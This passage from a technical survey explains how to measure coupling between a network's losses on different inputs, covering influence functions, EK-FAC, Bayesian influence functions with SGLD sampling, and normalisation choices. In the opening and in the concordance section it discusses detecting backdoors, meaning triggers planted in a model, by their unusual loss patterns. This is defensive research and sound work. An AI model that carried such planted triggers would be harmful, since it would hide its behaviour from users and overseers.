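Keenan and colleagues use predicted labels for both trusted and incoming inputs. They want to detect backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. If a trigger makes the model classify a ship as an aeroplane, the useful comparison is with other inputs that it classifies as aeroplanes. For language models, they use the average loss on the words the model generated. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) also uses the predicted label to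 explain predictions. One of its networks mistook a red truck for a car, and the training images that most supported this mistake were red cars.

In a logistic regression with two classes, the label affects only the sign and size of the gradient. If the model gives one label a probability of 99%, the gradient for that label is 0.01 times the input vector, and the gradient for the other label is 0.99 times the same vector, in the opposite direction. Changing an input's label from the likely one to the unlikely one therefore reverses all its couplings and makes them 99 times as large. With more than two classes, the gradients for different labels may not lie along the same line.

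A drawback of using predicted labels is that the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At 99.99% confidence, the multiplier falls to 0.0001, and every coupling with that input is a hundred times weaker than at 99%. Käming, Dawid and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised machine learning of topological phase transitions from experimental data*, saw this in a network that classified images of ultracold atoms. For one test image, almost every training image had an influence close to zero, which they attributed to the network's extreme certainty about that image. Such scores don't show that the prediction is independent of the training data.

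The problem is worse in least squares. If the label is the model's own prediction, the residual is zero, so the gradient and all the first-order scores are zero too. First-order scores are also zero for an observable that Keenan and colleagues use to recognize inputs unlike the training data. A model often spreads its probability over many classes for such inputs, so they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the whole distribution over classes moves when the parameters change. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum at the trained parameters and its gradient there is zero.

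The covariance can still reveal coupling in these cases, because it uses parameters some distance away from the trained ones. In the five-point regression with predicted labels, if we draw the parameters from a normal distribution with covariance $H^{-1}$, the covariance between the losses at two positions is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{5} + \frac{x x'}{10}\right)^2.$$

This is 0.5 for 2 and 4 and still 0 for 1 and −2. For 2 and −2 it is 0.02. Squaring removes the sign, so the method can no longer distinguish predictions that move together from those that move in opposite directions.

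### Covariance, correlation and concordance

Once we have the losses on two inputs at many sampled parameter settings, there are several ways to compare them. Covariance grows with the size of the fluctuations. Correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations, so only the pattern of the fluctuations matters. The concordance correlation coefficient also checks whether the two sets of losses have the same scale and average. If the two sets have correlation $r$, standard deviations $s$ and $s'$, and means $m$ and $m'$, it is

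$$r \cdot \frac{2\,s\,s'}{(m - m')^2 + s^2 + s'^2}.$$

Suppose the losses on a trusted input at five parameter settings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, in hundredths. The table compares them with the losses on three new inputs.

| New input | Losses | Covariance | Correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| B | 30, 10, 20, 50, 40 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| C | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

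Each measure ranks the inputs differently. Covariance rates B as far more strongly coupled to the trusted input than A, but only because B's losses fluctuate ten times as much. Correlation ranks C first, then A, then B. Concordance ranks A first because C's losses, though they follow exactly the same pattern as the trusted input's, are ten times as high.

In training data attribution, the same problem with covariance lets a few outliers rank highest for many different predictions. Barshan and colleagues propose looking for the sample with the greatest effect on the test loss for a given overall effect on the model, which amounts to dividing the influence by the square root of the sample's self-influence. For a single test input, this ranks samples exactly as a correlation would, because also dividing by the test input's self-influence wouldn't change their order.

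For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they collected the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Ordinary influence selected only 4,869 different images, and the network gave their labels an average probability of 0.51. Relative influence selected 26,550 different images, with an average probability of 0.92. In a network that guesses the origin of surnames, the most influential samples for "Vasyukov" under ordinary influence were Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese. Under relative influence, they were Russian names ending in "kov".

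Barshan and colleagues tested the adjustment by retraining a digit classifier after removing the top-ranked training image for each of 100 test images. The loss on the test image rose by an average of 0.0106 with ordinary influence and 0.0086 with relative influence, a difference well within the errors. But removing the images ranked highest by relative influence changed the losses on the rest of the training set about 13 times less.

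Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default for a similar reason, since losses on anomalous inputs tend to fluctuate strongly. Correlation also stops confidence from shrinking the scores, which makes them comparable between test inputs. Käming and colleagues used unnormalized influence, so they could compare scores only for the same test point.

Normalizing removes the size of the effect. Two coffee orders have a correlation of 1, and so do two cake orders, although fitting one cake order affects another 24 times as much as with coffee orders. Correlations may also be mostly noise if the losses on an input hardly vary, because they are then ratios of very small numbers. Covariance is better for measuring how much fitting one input would change another, and correlation is better for judging whether they depend on the parameters in the same way.

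Concordance depends on each input's average loss during sampling as well as on the coupling between inputs. Keenan and colleagues found that this average is often higher for backdoored inputs, and they suggest that the planted mechanism is more fragile than the normal ones. A detector can use this difference, but an input may also have low concordance simply because it is difficult.

### Gradients without curvature, and activations

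A simpler measure of similarity leaves out both the loss and the Hessian. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, consider the smallest parameter change that moves the output for one input by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and calculate how far it moves the output for another. If $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the two outputs, the second output moves by

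$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g \cdot g'}{\lVert g \rVert^2}.$$

Dividing by the lengths of both gradients instead gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, a symmetric score between −1 and 1. Charpiat and colleagues prove that, for most networks with a single output, two inputs with a score of 1 have equal outputs.

Charpiat and colleagues use the gradient of the output instead of the gradient of the loss because they worked with noisy labels. Once training has converged, the remaining errors are mostly label noise, so the gradients of the loss point in random directions. The gradient of the output requires no label and doesn't vanish when a prediction matches its label, which is an advantage over influence scores, at least when a single output is of interest. A model with $d$ outputs needs a $d \times d$ matrix for each pair of inputs, which they reduce to one number.

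Leaving out the Hessian is harder to justify. An order for one coffee and one cake has the gradient $(1, 1)$, so its cosine is 0.71 with both a coffee order and a cake order. If we weight the gradients by the inverse Hessian, the correlation is 0.20 with the coffee order and 0.98 with the cake order, because the training data constrain the price of cake much less than the price of coffee.

The plain cosine also depends on the units of the parameters. If the café stores the price of cake in dollars and the price of coffee in cents, the mixed order's gradient becomes $(1, 100)$, and its cosines become 0.01 with coffee and almost 1 with cake, although the predictions do not change. The undamped influence score stays the same because the Hessian changes along with the gradients. Charpiat and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the units and that natural gradients, which correct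 for curvature in a similar way, would remove this dependence. The plain cosine still describes one ordinary training step reasonably well, and Wei and colleagues found that it predicted the effects of short further training well.

The most common alternative compares activations, the values that a network's internal units take for each input. Charpiat and colleagues show how this relates to gradients. In a network that uses each weight only once, the gradient for a weight is the activation it multiplies times the effect of the receiving unit on the output. The inner product of two gradients is therefore

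$$g \cdot g' = \sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i(x)\, a_i(x'),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the $i$-th activation for input $x$. The weight $\lambda_i$ is large when the units that receive this activation strongly affect the output for both inputs. Comparing activations directly omits these weights or fixes them in advance. Two inputs can then look similar because of a shared activation that affects neither output.

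Activations take much less computation to obtain because they require no gradients. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) cites the computation needed for gradients as a reason to develop a similarity measure that uses only a forward pass, the calculation that produces an output. Activations can also work better in practice, as they did when Li and colleagues searched for harmful training examples. Adam and colleagues describe the relationship between activation similarity and functional coupling as an open question. The formula above answers it for plain gradients, but the inverse Hessian mixes contributions from different weights, so influence scores can't be broken down as simply.

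### Parameters that a whole class shares

A classifier usually has a bias for each class, a learned number it adds to that class's score whatever the input. Changing the bias for "dog" affects every image of a dog, so all inputs with the same label are coupled to some extent, even if the network recognizes them by entirely different features.

For example, suppose two images have the same label but share no active features. If their gradients for two feature weights and the bias are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, their cosine is 0.5, all of it due to the bias. The intercept has the same effect in the five-point regression, where it adds 1/5 to the coupling of every pair.

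Adam and colleagues found that in real networks, with some sampling settings, noise in the last layer made the losses on all inputs with the same label rise and fall together. This effect could dominate the correlations between losses. They recovered the labels perfectly from ten sampling steps on an untrained network, so scores that group images by class are not, by themselves, evidence that the network has learned anything about the classes.

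The inputs do depend on the same bias, but this coupling isn't informative about how the network recognizes them. One can exclude pairs with the same label, as Adam and colleagues do when they draw maps of their scores. Keenan and colleagues do the same with predicted labels when they map all the test inputs together. But this also discards useful comparisons, such as whether the network recognizes a suspicious aeroplane in the same way as other aeroplanes. One can instead leave the last layer out of the calculation, which Adam and colleagues say is common practice with gradients and activations.

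Comparing scores within a class keeps those pairs. The bias raises the scores of normal and abnormal members alike, so large differences between them must have another cause. Käming and colleagues used such differences to find two physical phases that they had given the same label. For a test image from one phase, the influence of training images with that label formed two plateaus, one for each phase, almost a factor of ten apart with sharp dips in between. Their reweighted samples came from the training set, but the argument also applies to samples outside it.

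### Coupling and causation

The model was never trained on the outside sample, so a high score between an incoming input and a trusted outside sample doesn't show provenance. The sample didn't cause the model's behavior, however the score is normalized. When Keenan and colleagues ask whether a trusted sample can "explain" an output, they are asking only whether the output responds to parameter changes in much the same way as the model's output on that sample.

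Coupling also may not reflect a shared mechanism. Adam and colleagues describe their scores as showing "functional correlation, not causation". The sampling changes the parameters and measures both losses, so in that sense the parameter changes cause the losses to move together. But a score adds up the effects of many parameters and doesn't identify the ones responsible.

Two inputs can even be coupled without using any of the same parameters. Suppose a café's training data consist of three receipts for a coffee and a cake together, one for a coffee alone and one for a cake alone. The Hessian and its inverse are

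$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{7}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now adding weight to a coffee receipt that is 7 cents too high raises the estimated price of coffee by 4 cents per unit of added weight and lowers the estimated price of cake by 3 cents. The combined receipts largely fix the sum of the two prices, so when one goes up the other comes down. The correlation between the two predictions is −0.75, although one uses only the price of coffee and the other only the price of cake.

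Changing one part of the model at a time can distinguish this kind of coupling from a shared mechanism. Setting the price of coffee to zero makes the prediction for a coffee order wrong but doesn't change the prediction for a cake order. The equivalent test in a neural network is to disable the units the model uses for one input and check whether the loss on the other input also rises.

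## Estimating the scores in large networks

In a large network the gradients are easy to compute, but the Hessian is not, because with a billion parameters it has $10^{18}$ entries. Conjugate gradients and the stochastic recursion avoid storing it, but they need a new run for every input, which is too slow for comparing thousands of inputs. Two other methods scale better. One replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix that can be inverted once and reused. The other perturbs the parameters many times and records which losses rise and fall together, so it needs no Hessian.

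### EK-FAC

The first method is eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It began as a way to speed up training, and Grosse and colleagues adapted it to influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

EK-FAC starts from the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible. For a model that outputs probabilities, it equals the average outer product of each gradient with itself if the labels are sampled from the model's predictions rather than taken from the data.

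The next simplification is to treat the layers as independent, which leaves one block of curvature per layer. A block is still too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries. But each weight's gradient is a product $a_i d_j$, where $a_i$ is the activation the weight multiplies and $d_j$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output it feeds. An entry of the block is therefore an average of four factors, and EK-FAC splits it into two averages:

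$$\mathbb{E}[a_i a_k\, d_j d_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_i a_k]\;\mathbb{E}[d_j d_l].$$

This is a Kronecker product of two matrices, each with a million entries here. Inverting both takes about $2 \times 10^9$ operations, while inverting the full block would take about $10^{18}$.

In practice, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of data, draw labels from its predictions, and average the products of activations and the products of slopes in each layer.
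2. Compute the eigenvectors of both matrices. Together they define a set of perpendicular directions for the layer's weights.
3. Go through the data again and measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions. This is the eigenvalue correction.
4. For each input to be scored, compute the gradient, express it in these directions, and divide each component by the square root of the measured curvature plus damping.

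After the last step, the score of any pair is an ordinary dot product (with a minus sign if we follow the influence formula). Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's average curvature.

A small example shows why the third step matters. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. In 80% of the data, only the first input is active and only the first output affects the loss. In the other 20%, the same is true of the second input and the second output. If all the active values are 1, the true curvature is 0.8 for the weight from the first input to the first output, 0.2 for the weight from the second input to the second output, and zero for the two crossing weights. The product of averages gives 0.64 and 0.04 for the first two weights and 0.16 for each crossing weight. It understates the second curvature fivefold, so it exaggerates any influence through that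 weight fivefold. It also treats the crossing weights as constrained, although the data don't constrain them, and an unusual input might well use those weights. Measuring the curvature along each direction restores the correct values.

Even with the correction, the directions come from the Kronecker factors, and EK-FAC still ignores curvature that links different layers. In the café example, where most receipts list a coffee and a cake together, the two predictions had a correlation of −0.75, which came entirely from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. If the two prices were in different layers, EK-FAC would set those entries to zero and miss the correlation, and more data would not reduce this error.

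In a transformer, each weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a text, which complicates the calculation. Grosse and colleagues compute the two factors as if tokens were independent, then use the exact summed gradients for the eigenvalue correction. They also restrict the calculation to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treat the attention weights as fixed.

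They tested the estimates against the proximal Bregman response function, the local response that influence functions approximate. On small regression and image tasks and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the stochastic recursion, and both were more accurate than plain dot products of gradients. With several measured inputs, EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster because it fits the curvature once for all of them.

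Memory can still be a problem. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, EK-FAC stores $M/P + P/M + 1$ extra numbers per weight, which is 3 for a square layer and 5.25 if one side is four times as wide as the other. Each gradient is also as large as the model. To search millions of training texts for many queries at once, Grosse and colleagues compressed each query's gradient matrices to rank 32, with negligible error in the scores. Comparing a few thousand outside inputs requires far fewer gradients than searching training data, so storing them is much less of a problem.

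### Why the derivative of an average is a covariance

The second method, the Bayesian influence function (BIF), replaces the single set of trained parameters with a probability distribution over parameters. It measures how the observable's average over this distribution changes, rather than how its value at the new minimum changes.

Let the probability of parameters $w$ be proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$, where $L$ is the total training loss, so that parameters with a low loss are likely. Giving a sample $z$ extra weight $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon\,\ell(z; w)$ to the loss, and the average of the observable becomes

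$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\phi] = \frac{\int \phi(w)\, e^{-L(w)-\varepsilon \ell(z;w)}\,dw}{\int e^{-L(w)-\varepsilon \ell(z;w)}\,dw}.$$

Differentiating the numerator brings down a factor of $-\ell$ inside the integral, and so does differentiating the denominator. By the quotient rule, at $\varepsilon = 0$,

$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\phi] = -\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\ell] + \mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] = -\operatorname{Cov}(\ell, \phi).$$

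No Hessian appears, and the derivation never assumes a single minimum.

Suppose only two parameter settings are possible and they are equally likely. The loss on $z$ is 1 at the first and 3 at the second, and the observable is 10 at the first and 20 at the second. The covariance is 5, so an extra weight of 0.1 should lower the average observable by 0.5. The exact calculation multiplies the two probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$ and $e^{-0.3}$ and rescales them, which lowers the average from 15 to 14.502. The average falls because extra weight on $z$ makes the second setting, which fits $z$ worse and has the higher observable, less likely. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) illustrates the same argument with a cloud of sampled parameters. If the loss and the observable are uncorrelated across the cloud, reweighting it does not change the average.

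The identity is much older than its use in neural networks. Physicists know it as a fluctuation–response relation, and Bayesian statisticians use it to measure how much their conclusions depend on their assumptions. They can estimate the effect of a slightly different prior or a reweighted observation using parameters already drawn from the posterior distribution. Kreer and colleagues credit this approach to work by Ryan Giordano, Tamara Broderick and Michael Jordan on covariances and robustness; to Giordano and Broderick's "Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife", which extends Jaeckel's idea to posterior averages; and to Yukito Iba. Kreer and colleagues add a local version that describes a single trained network.

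### Sampling near the trained weights

A large network has a vast number of good parameter settings, and most of them belong to networks quite unlike the one under study. Kreer and colleagues therefore confine the distribution to the neighbourhood of the trained weights $w^*$:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the training loss constrains the parameters, and the localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly they are penalised for distance from $w^*$.

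To draw from this distribution they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from $w^*$, each step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k \in B_t}\nabla \ell(z_k; w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size, $B_t$ is a random batch of $m$ of the $n$ training samples, and $\eta_t$ is a vector of standard normal noise. The first term in the bracket pulls the parameters towards a lower loss, the second pulls them back to $w^*$, and the noise keeps them moving. After each step, the model runs on every input of interest and the program records the losses. The covariance between any two columns of this record, with the sign reversed, is the estimated BIF for that pair. One run of the sampler therefore scores all pairs, and the inputs of interest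 need only forward passes.

In the original café, with its 96 coffee receipts and 4 cake receipts, we can work out exactly what SGLD does. With $\beta = 1$ and no localisation, the price of coffee should have a variance of 1/96 and the price of cake a variance of 1/4. If every step uses all the receipts, the variance that SGLD actually produces in a direction of curvature $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{c\,(1 - \epsilon c/4)}.$$

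With a step size of 0.01, the variance is 32% too large for coffee and 1% too large for cake. Above about 0.042, the price of coffee swings more and more widely and the sampler diverges. A smaller step size reduces the error but slows the sampler down. The price of cake takes about 50 steps to lose most of its correlation with its earlier value at a step size of 0.01, and about 500 steps at 0.001. The sharpest direction therefore limits the step size, and the flattest one determines how many steps we need. Random batches add noise, which increases the variance further.

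Localisation mostly affects flat directions. With $\gamma = 4$, the variance falls from 1/4 to 1/8 for cake, but only from 1/96 to 1/100 for coffee. Lowering $\beta$ widens the distribution in every direction that the data constrain. In practice, researchers tune the product $n\beta$ as a single number, which acts as an effective sample size. Kreer and colleagues used 200 for a network trained on tens of thousands of images, so the training loss constrained the parameters far more weakly than it would in a true Bayesian posterior.

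### The damped formula inside the covariance

To compare the two routes, suppose the distribution is roughly normal near $w^*$. Its covariance matrix is then $\Sigma = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$. Expanding both functions around $w^*$ to second order gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell, \phi) \approx \nabla\ell^{\top}\Sigma\,\nabla\phi \;+\; \frac12\operatorname{tr}\big(H_\ell\,\Sigma\,H_\phi\,\Sigma\big),$$

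where $H_\ell$ and $H_\phi$ are the Hessians of the sample's loss and the observable. Products of a linear and a quadratic term drop out because the normal distribution is symmetric.

The first term is the classical influence formula with damping, up to its sign and a constant. Since $\Sigma$ equals $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(H + \tfrac{\gamma}{\beta} I\big)^{-1}$, the effective damping is $\gamma/\beta$. Raising the localisation strength $\gamma$ therefore has the same effect on the ranking of first-order scores as lowering the inverse temperature $\beta$.

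For the image network, Kreer and colleagues ran the BIF with $n\beta = 200$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, which amounts to a damping of 50 on the Hessian of the average loss. They ran EK-FAC on the same network with a damping of $10^{-8}$. In any direction with a curvature well below 50, the first term of their BIF is close to plain gradient similarity, whereas EK-FAC gives flat directions very large weight. Because the damping differs so much, the two estimates approximate different quantities, though both can be useful.

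Kreer and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues both acknowledge that the normal approximation isn't valid for real networks, because their Hessians have directions of zero curvature. In some of these directions, the covariance is much more informative than the damped formula. Suppose the training loss along one direction is $100w^4$. Its curvature at the minimum is zero, so the damped formula gives this direction a variance of $1/\gamma$, which is 1 if $\gamma = 1$ and 10 if $\gamma = 0.1$. But the loss rises steeply a short distance away, so the true variance with $\beta = 1$ is about 0.033 for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.034 for $\gamma = 0.1$. Sampling takes this rise into account, so the arbitrary choice of $\gamma$ hardly matters. If the loss is perfectly flat along a direction, the BIF depends on $\gamma$ as much as the damped formula does on its damping.

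### Observables with zero gradient

The second term of the expansion explains why sampling still reveals coupling in the five-point regression when the labels are the model's own predictions. If the parameters move by $\delta$, the prediction at $x$ moves by $u^{\top}\delta$, and the loss there becomes $\tfrac12 (u^{\top}\delta)^2$. Its gradient at the trained parameters is zero, so the first term vanishes, and its Hessian is $uu^{\top}$. With $\Sigma = H^{-1}$, the second term is

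$$\frac12\operatorname{tr}\big(uu^{\top}H^{-1}u'u'^{\top}H^{-1}\big) = \frac12\big(u^{\top}H^{-1}u'\big)^2,$$

or half the squared coupling between the two predictions. Here it is the exact covariance, because the losses have no higher-order terms.

Dividing the covariance of the losses by their two standard deviations gives their correlation, which is the square of the correlation between the predictions. For positions 2 and 4, the losses have a correlation of about 0.93, which is the squared correlation from Cook's formula for a single prediction.

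The same argument works for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a classifier's original output and its output after the parameters move, which also has zero gradient at the trained parameters. In a logistic regression that gives its two classes probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it is approximately $\tfrac12\,p(1-p)(x^{\top}\delta)^2$. The covariance between the divergences for two inputs is then

$$\frac12\,p(1-p)\;p'(1-p')\;\big(x^{\top}\Sigma\,x'\big)^2.$$

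It still shrinks as the model becomes more confident, and it no longer has a sign. Its signal is also weaker than a first-order one. With ten times as much data of the same kind and no localisation, $\Sigma$ shrinks by a factor of 10, so the first term of the expansion also shrinks by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. A wide distribution makes such coupling easier to detect.

An alternative to sampling is to use EK-FAC to score one of the network's raw outputs instead of a loss. This keeps the sign, but it requires choosing which output to use.

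### Comparisons with retraining

Researchers mostly judge these estimators by the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They retrain the model on many random subsets of its training data and record the loss on each test input. For each subset, they predict that loss by adding up the influence scores of the samples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. Removing many samples at once makes the effect easier to distinguish from training noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the LDS tests only how well a method predicts changes in the average outcome, and propose versions that also cover changes in spread.

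Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with EK-FAC, plain gradient similarity and TRAK, a method that compresses gradients by random projection. They used CIFAR-10 and an image network with about two million parameters, retrained it on 100 random subsets, and repeated the experiment five times. The BIF did slightly better than EK-FAC when the set of training images under study was small. It did slightly worse when the set was large, but that difference was within the margin of error. Both consistently beat the other two methods, though TRAK normally averages over several models and was used with only one here. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

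Three things weaken this result. The scores varied considerably between the five repetitions, which led Kreer and colleagues to suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions don't capture the effects of individual samples. The model they scored was trained for eight epochs, but the retrained models were trained for only one. Their definition of the LDS is also unusual. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correlate predictions with outcomes across subsets, which tests whether a method identifies which data help. Kreer and colleagues correlate them across test images within each subset, so a method could get a high LDS just by giving distinctive scores to images that are always hard.

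The BIF did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.110 for the BIF, even with the best sampler settings found in a wide search. They attribute the BIF's low score to the sampler and expect better settings to close the gap. They may be right, but for now EK-FAC has the stronger evidence on language models, although its score is also low and barely above that of gradient similarity.

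All these tests reweight training samples. For pairs in which neither input was in the training set, the evidence is indirect.

### Speed, and which route to take

On larger models, Kreer and colleagues compared only computing time, because retraining required too much compute. They scored 400 training texts against 18 queries on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory.

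Most of EK-FAC's time went into fitting the curvature, which it does once per model. Kreer and colleagues fitted it on a million texts and used a memory-saving mode that moves part of the work off the GPU. With a smaller fitting set or many more inputs to score, BIF's speed advantage would shrink, and EK-FAC could become the faster method. Their BIF chains were also short, at 500 steps each. In a perfectly flat direction, plain SGLD with their settings would take roughly 1,300 steps to become largely independent of its starting point, though scaling the steps separately for each parameter, as their preferred variant does, can shorten this. So the speed comparison doesn't establish that BIF's scores were accurate.

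| | EK-FAC | Local BIF |
|---|---|---|
| Work before scoring | One pass over the fitting data, eigenvectors for every layer, then a second pass | Tuning the sampler |
| Work for each input | One gradient | One forward pass per draw |
| Extra storage | Two factors and a set of curvatures per layer (41 GiB for Pythia-2.8B) | One loss per input and draw |
| Main error | Independent layers and Kronecker factors | Too few draws and a biased sampler |
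| Suitable models | Linear and convolutional layers | Any differentiable model |

EK-FAC is the better choice when many inputs will go through the same model, or when they arrive one at a time, because it requires only one gradient for each new input. The BIF requires a forward pass at every sampled parameter setting, which means either having stored those settings or running the sampler again. With 2,000 sampled settings, scoring 1,000 inputs takes two million forward passes.

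The BIF is preferable for a small set of inputs on a very large model, for layers that EK-FAC doesn't cover, and for observables with zero gradient. It also suits questions about single tokens, because the same forward passes give the loss on every token. In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found that the losses on words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle", were strongly correlated. For important questions, it would be sensible to score a sample of pairs with both the BIF and EK-FAC, using matched damping, since their sources of error are unrelated.

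### Checking the sampler

More draws reduce the noise in a BIF but not the bias of the sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* why the usual guarantees for SGLD don't cover neural networks. The proofs assume that the gradient of the loss grows at most linearly with distance from the minimum. Even a deep linear network, which just multiplies several weight matrices together, violates this assumption.

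The loss $100w^4$ has the same problem. With a step size of 0.01, the gradient step from $w = 1$ lands at −1, and from any point further out it lands further still from the minimum. The sampler will therefore diverge if it runs for long enough. However, a chain that starts at the minimum typically stays within about 0.2 of it, and would need an extremely unlikely burst of noise to reach 1. SGLD can therefore give useful local results without a global guarantee.

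To test whether it does, Hitchcock and Hoogland use a quantity with a known answer, the local learning coefficient. It describes how quickly the volume of good parameters shrinks as the allowed loss approaches its minimum. We can estimate it by multiplying $\beta$ by the average amount by which the total loss exceeds its value at the minimum. In an ordinary bowl it equals half the number of parameters, so for the café it should be 1. SGLD with a step size of 0.01 gives 1.16 because of the excess variance we calculated above. For $100w^4$ the correct value is 1/4 instead of 1/2, because the loss is flatter near its minimum.

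Theorists have worked out the exact coefficient for deep linear networks of any size. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million parameters. A version of SGLD that adapts each parameter's step size to the recent size of its gradients was the most faithful, and Kreer and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues use this version. Their benchmark tests the average loss, so a sampler could do well on it and still distort the covariance between two particular inputs.

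When there is no known answer to compare with, as in a new network, the simplest warning sign is a training loss that keeps rising during sampling. The chain starts at the trained weights, where the loss is low, so at first the losses on most inputs tend to rise together. Keeping those early steps makes unrelated inputs look coupled. Discarding them as a "burn-in" period prevents this. On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues found that with a burn-in of 100 steps, the LDS hardly depended on the other settings, as long as the loss had levelled off.

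Running several independent chains shows how noisy a score is. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) gives each chain its own noise and its own data, and reports the standard error across chains. Keenan and colleagues use a single chain, so they can't make this check. Chains can agree and still be biased, because a step size that is too large distorts all of them in the same way. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps would reveal that error.

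### Newer estimators

Much of the work in 2026 has gone into reducing the storage and computation that gradient methods need. TRAK and its successors store a compressed gradient for every training sample, which can take tens of terabytes. *LoRIF* makes use of these gradients being close to low-rank matrices. On models with up to 70 billion parameters, it needed up to 20 times less storage than LoGra, an earlier method, and answered queries up to 20 times faster, with attributions at least as good. It should also work for inputs outside the training set, because it still scores samples by their gradients at the finished model. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) departs further from influence functions and ranks training samples by an information-loss criterion.

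Other researchers differentiate through the training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses a method called MAGIC, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data so that the final model depends only on the sample weights. It then computes the exact derivative as a sum of contributions from every training step. This works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the sample weights, which can require altering the optimizer, for example by adding a small constant under a square root. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) estimates the whole matrix of influences for many samples and queries with a limited amount of computation.

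These derivatives are better than EK-FAC or the BIF for establishing provenance, because they follow the actual training history. They are less suitable for measuring shared dependence, because they require the training data and a repeatable training run, and someone comparing two new inputs may have only the finished weights.

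## Do inputs with coupled losses share a mechanism?

A mechanism is a computation in a network, together with the weights that carry it out. Because coupling alone doesn't establish a shared mechanism, we need to test the measure on inputs whose mechanisms we already know. Coupling should be near zero for two inputs that the network handles by separate mechanisms, and clearly higher for two that it handles by the same one. The second check is needed because a measure that always gave zero would pass the first.

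The two kinds of pair must also be equally similar on the surface. Prompts that share words use the same embeddings (a language model's learned vectors for words), and photographs with similar colours activate the same early filters. That overlap alone can make the losses on two inputs rise and fall together, even if the network processes the inputs differently afterwards.

### Why separate weights give zero coupling

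Adam and colleagues prove that the first check should succeed under certain conditions. Suppose a network's parameters split into two groups, $w_A$ and $w_B$. The loss on every addition problem depends only on $w_A$, and the loss on every division problem depends only on $w_B$. If the training data contain nothing else, the training loss is a sum, $L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B)$, and the distribution that SGLD samples around the trained weights is a product:

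$$p(w_A, w_B) \propto e^{-\beta L_A(w_A) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w_A - w_A^*\rVert^2}\;\, e^{-\beta L_B(w_B) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w_B - w_B^*\rVert^2}.$$

The two groups therefore vary independently. The loss on an addition problem depends only on one group and the loss on a division problem only on the other, so the covariance of the two losses is exactly zero. The proof doesn't require the loss to be bowl-shaped, so it also covers flat directions.

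The original café meets these conditions, so the score between a coffee order and a cake order is zero. The café with combined receipts doesn't, because those receipts tie the two prices together in the training loss. Language models are more like the second café, since almost any text they train on involves many skills.

The penalty on distance from the trained weights must also separate into two parts, and it does here because it treats all directions alike. For the same reason, the proof still works if two mechanisms use the same weights but in perpendicular directions. If the directions are not perpendicular, the penalty does not separate and some coupling remains, mostly where the training loss is flat.

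Adam and colleagues concede that real networks may not keep their mechanisms in disjoint sets of weights. A single unit often takes part in several unrelated computations (polysemanticity), and the mechanisms may separate only after a change of coordinates. The converse of the theorem is false, since inputs that share parameters can have uncoupled losses when the parameters' contributions cancel, as they do for inputs 1 and −2 in the five-point regression.

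### Addition and division in one network

To test the prediction, Adam and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 equals 3. They trained it until it made no errors on the training set, then computed the loss kernel for 10,000 problems, half from each task. The loss kernel is the matrix of covariances between the losses on all pairs of inputs.

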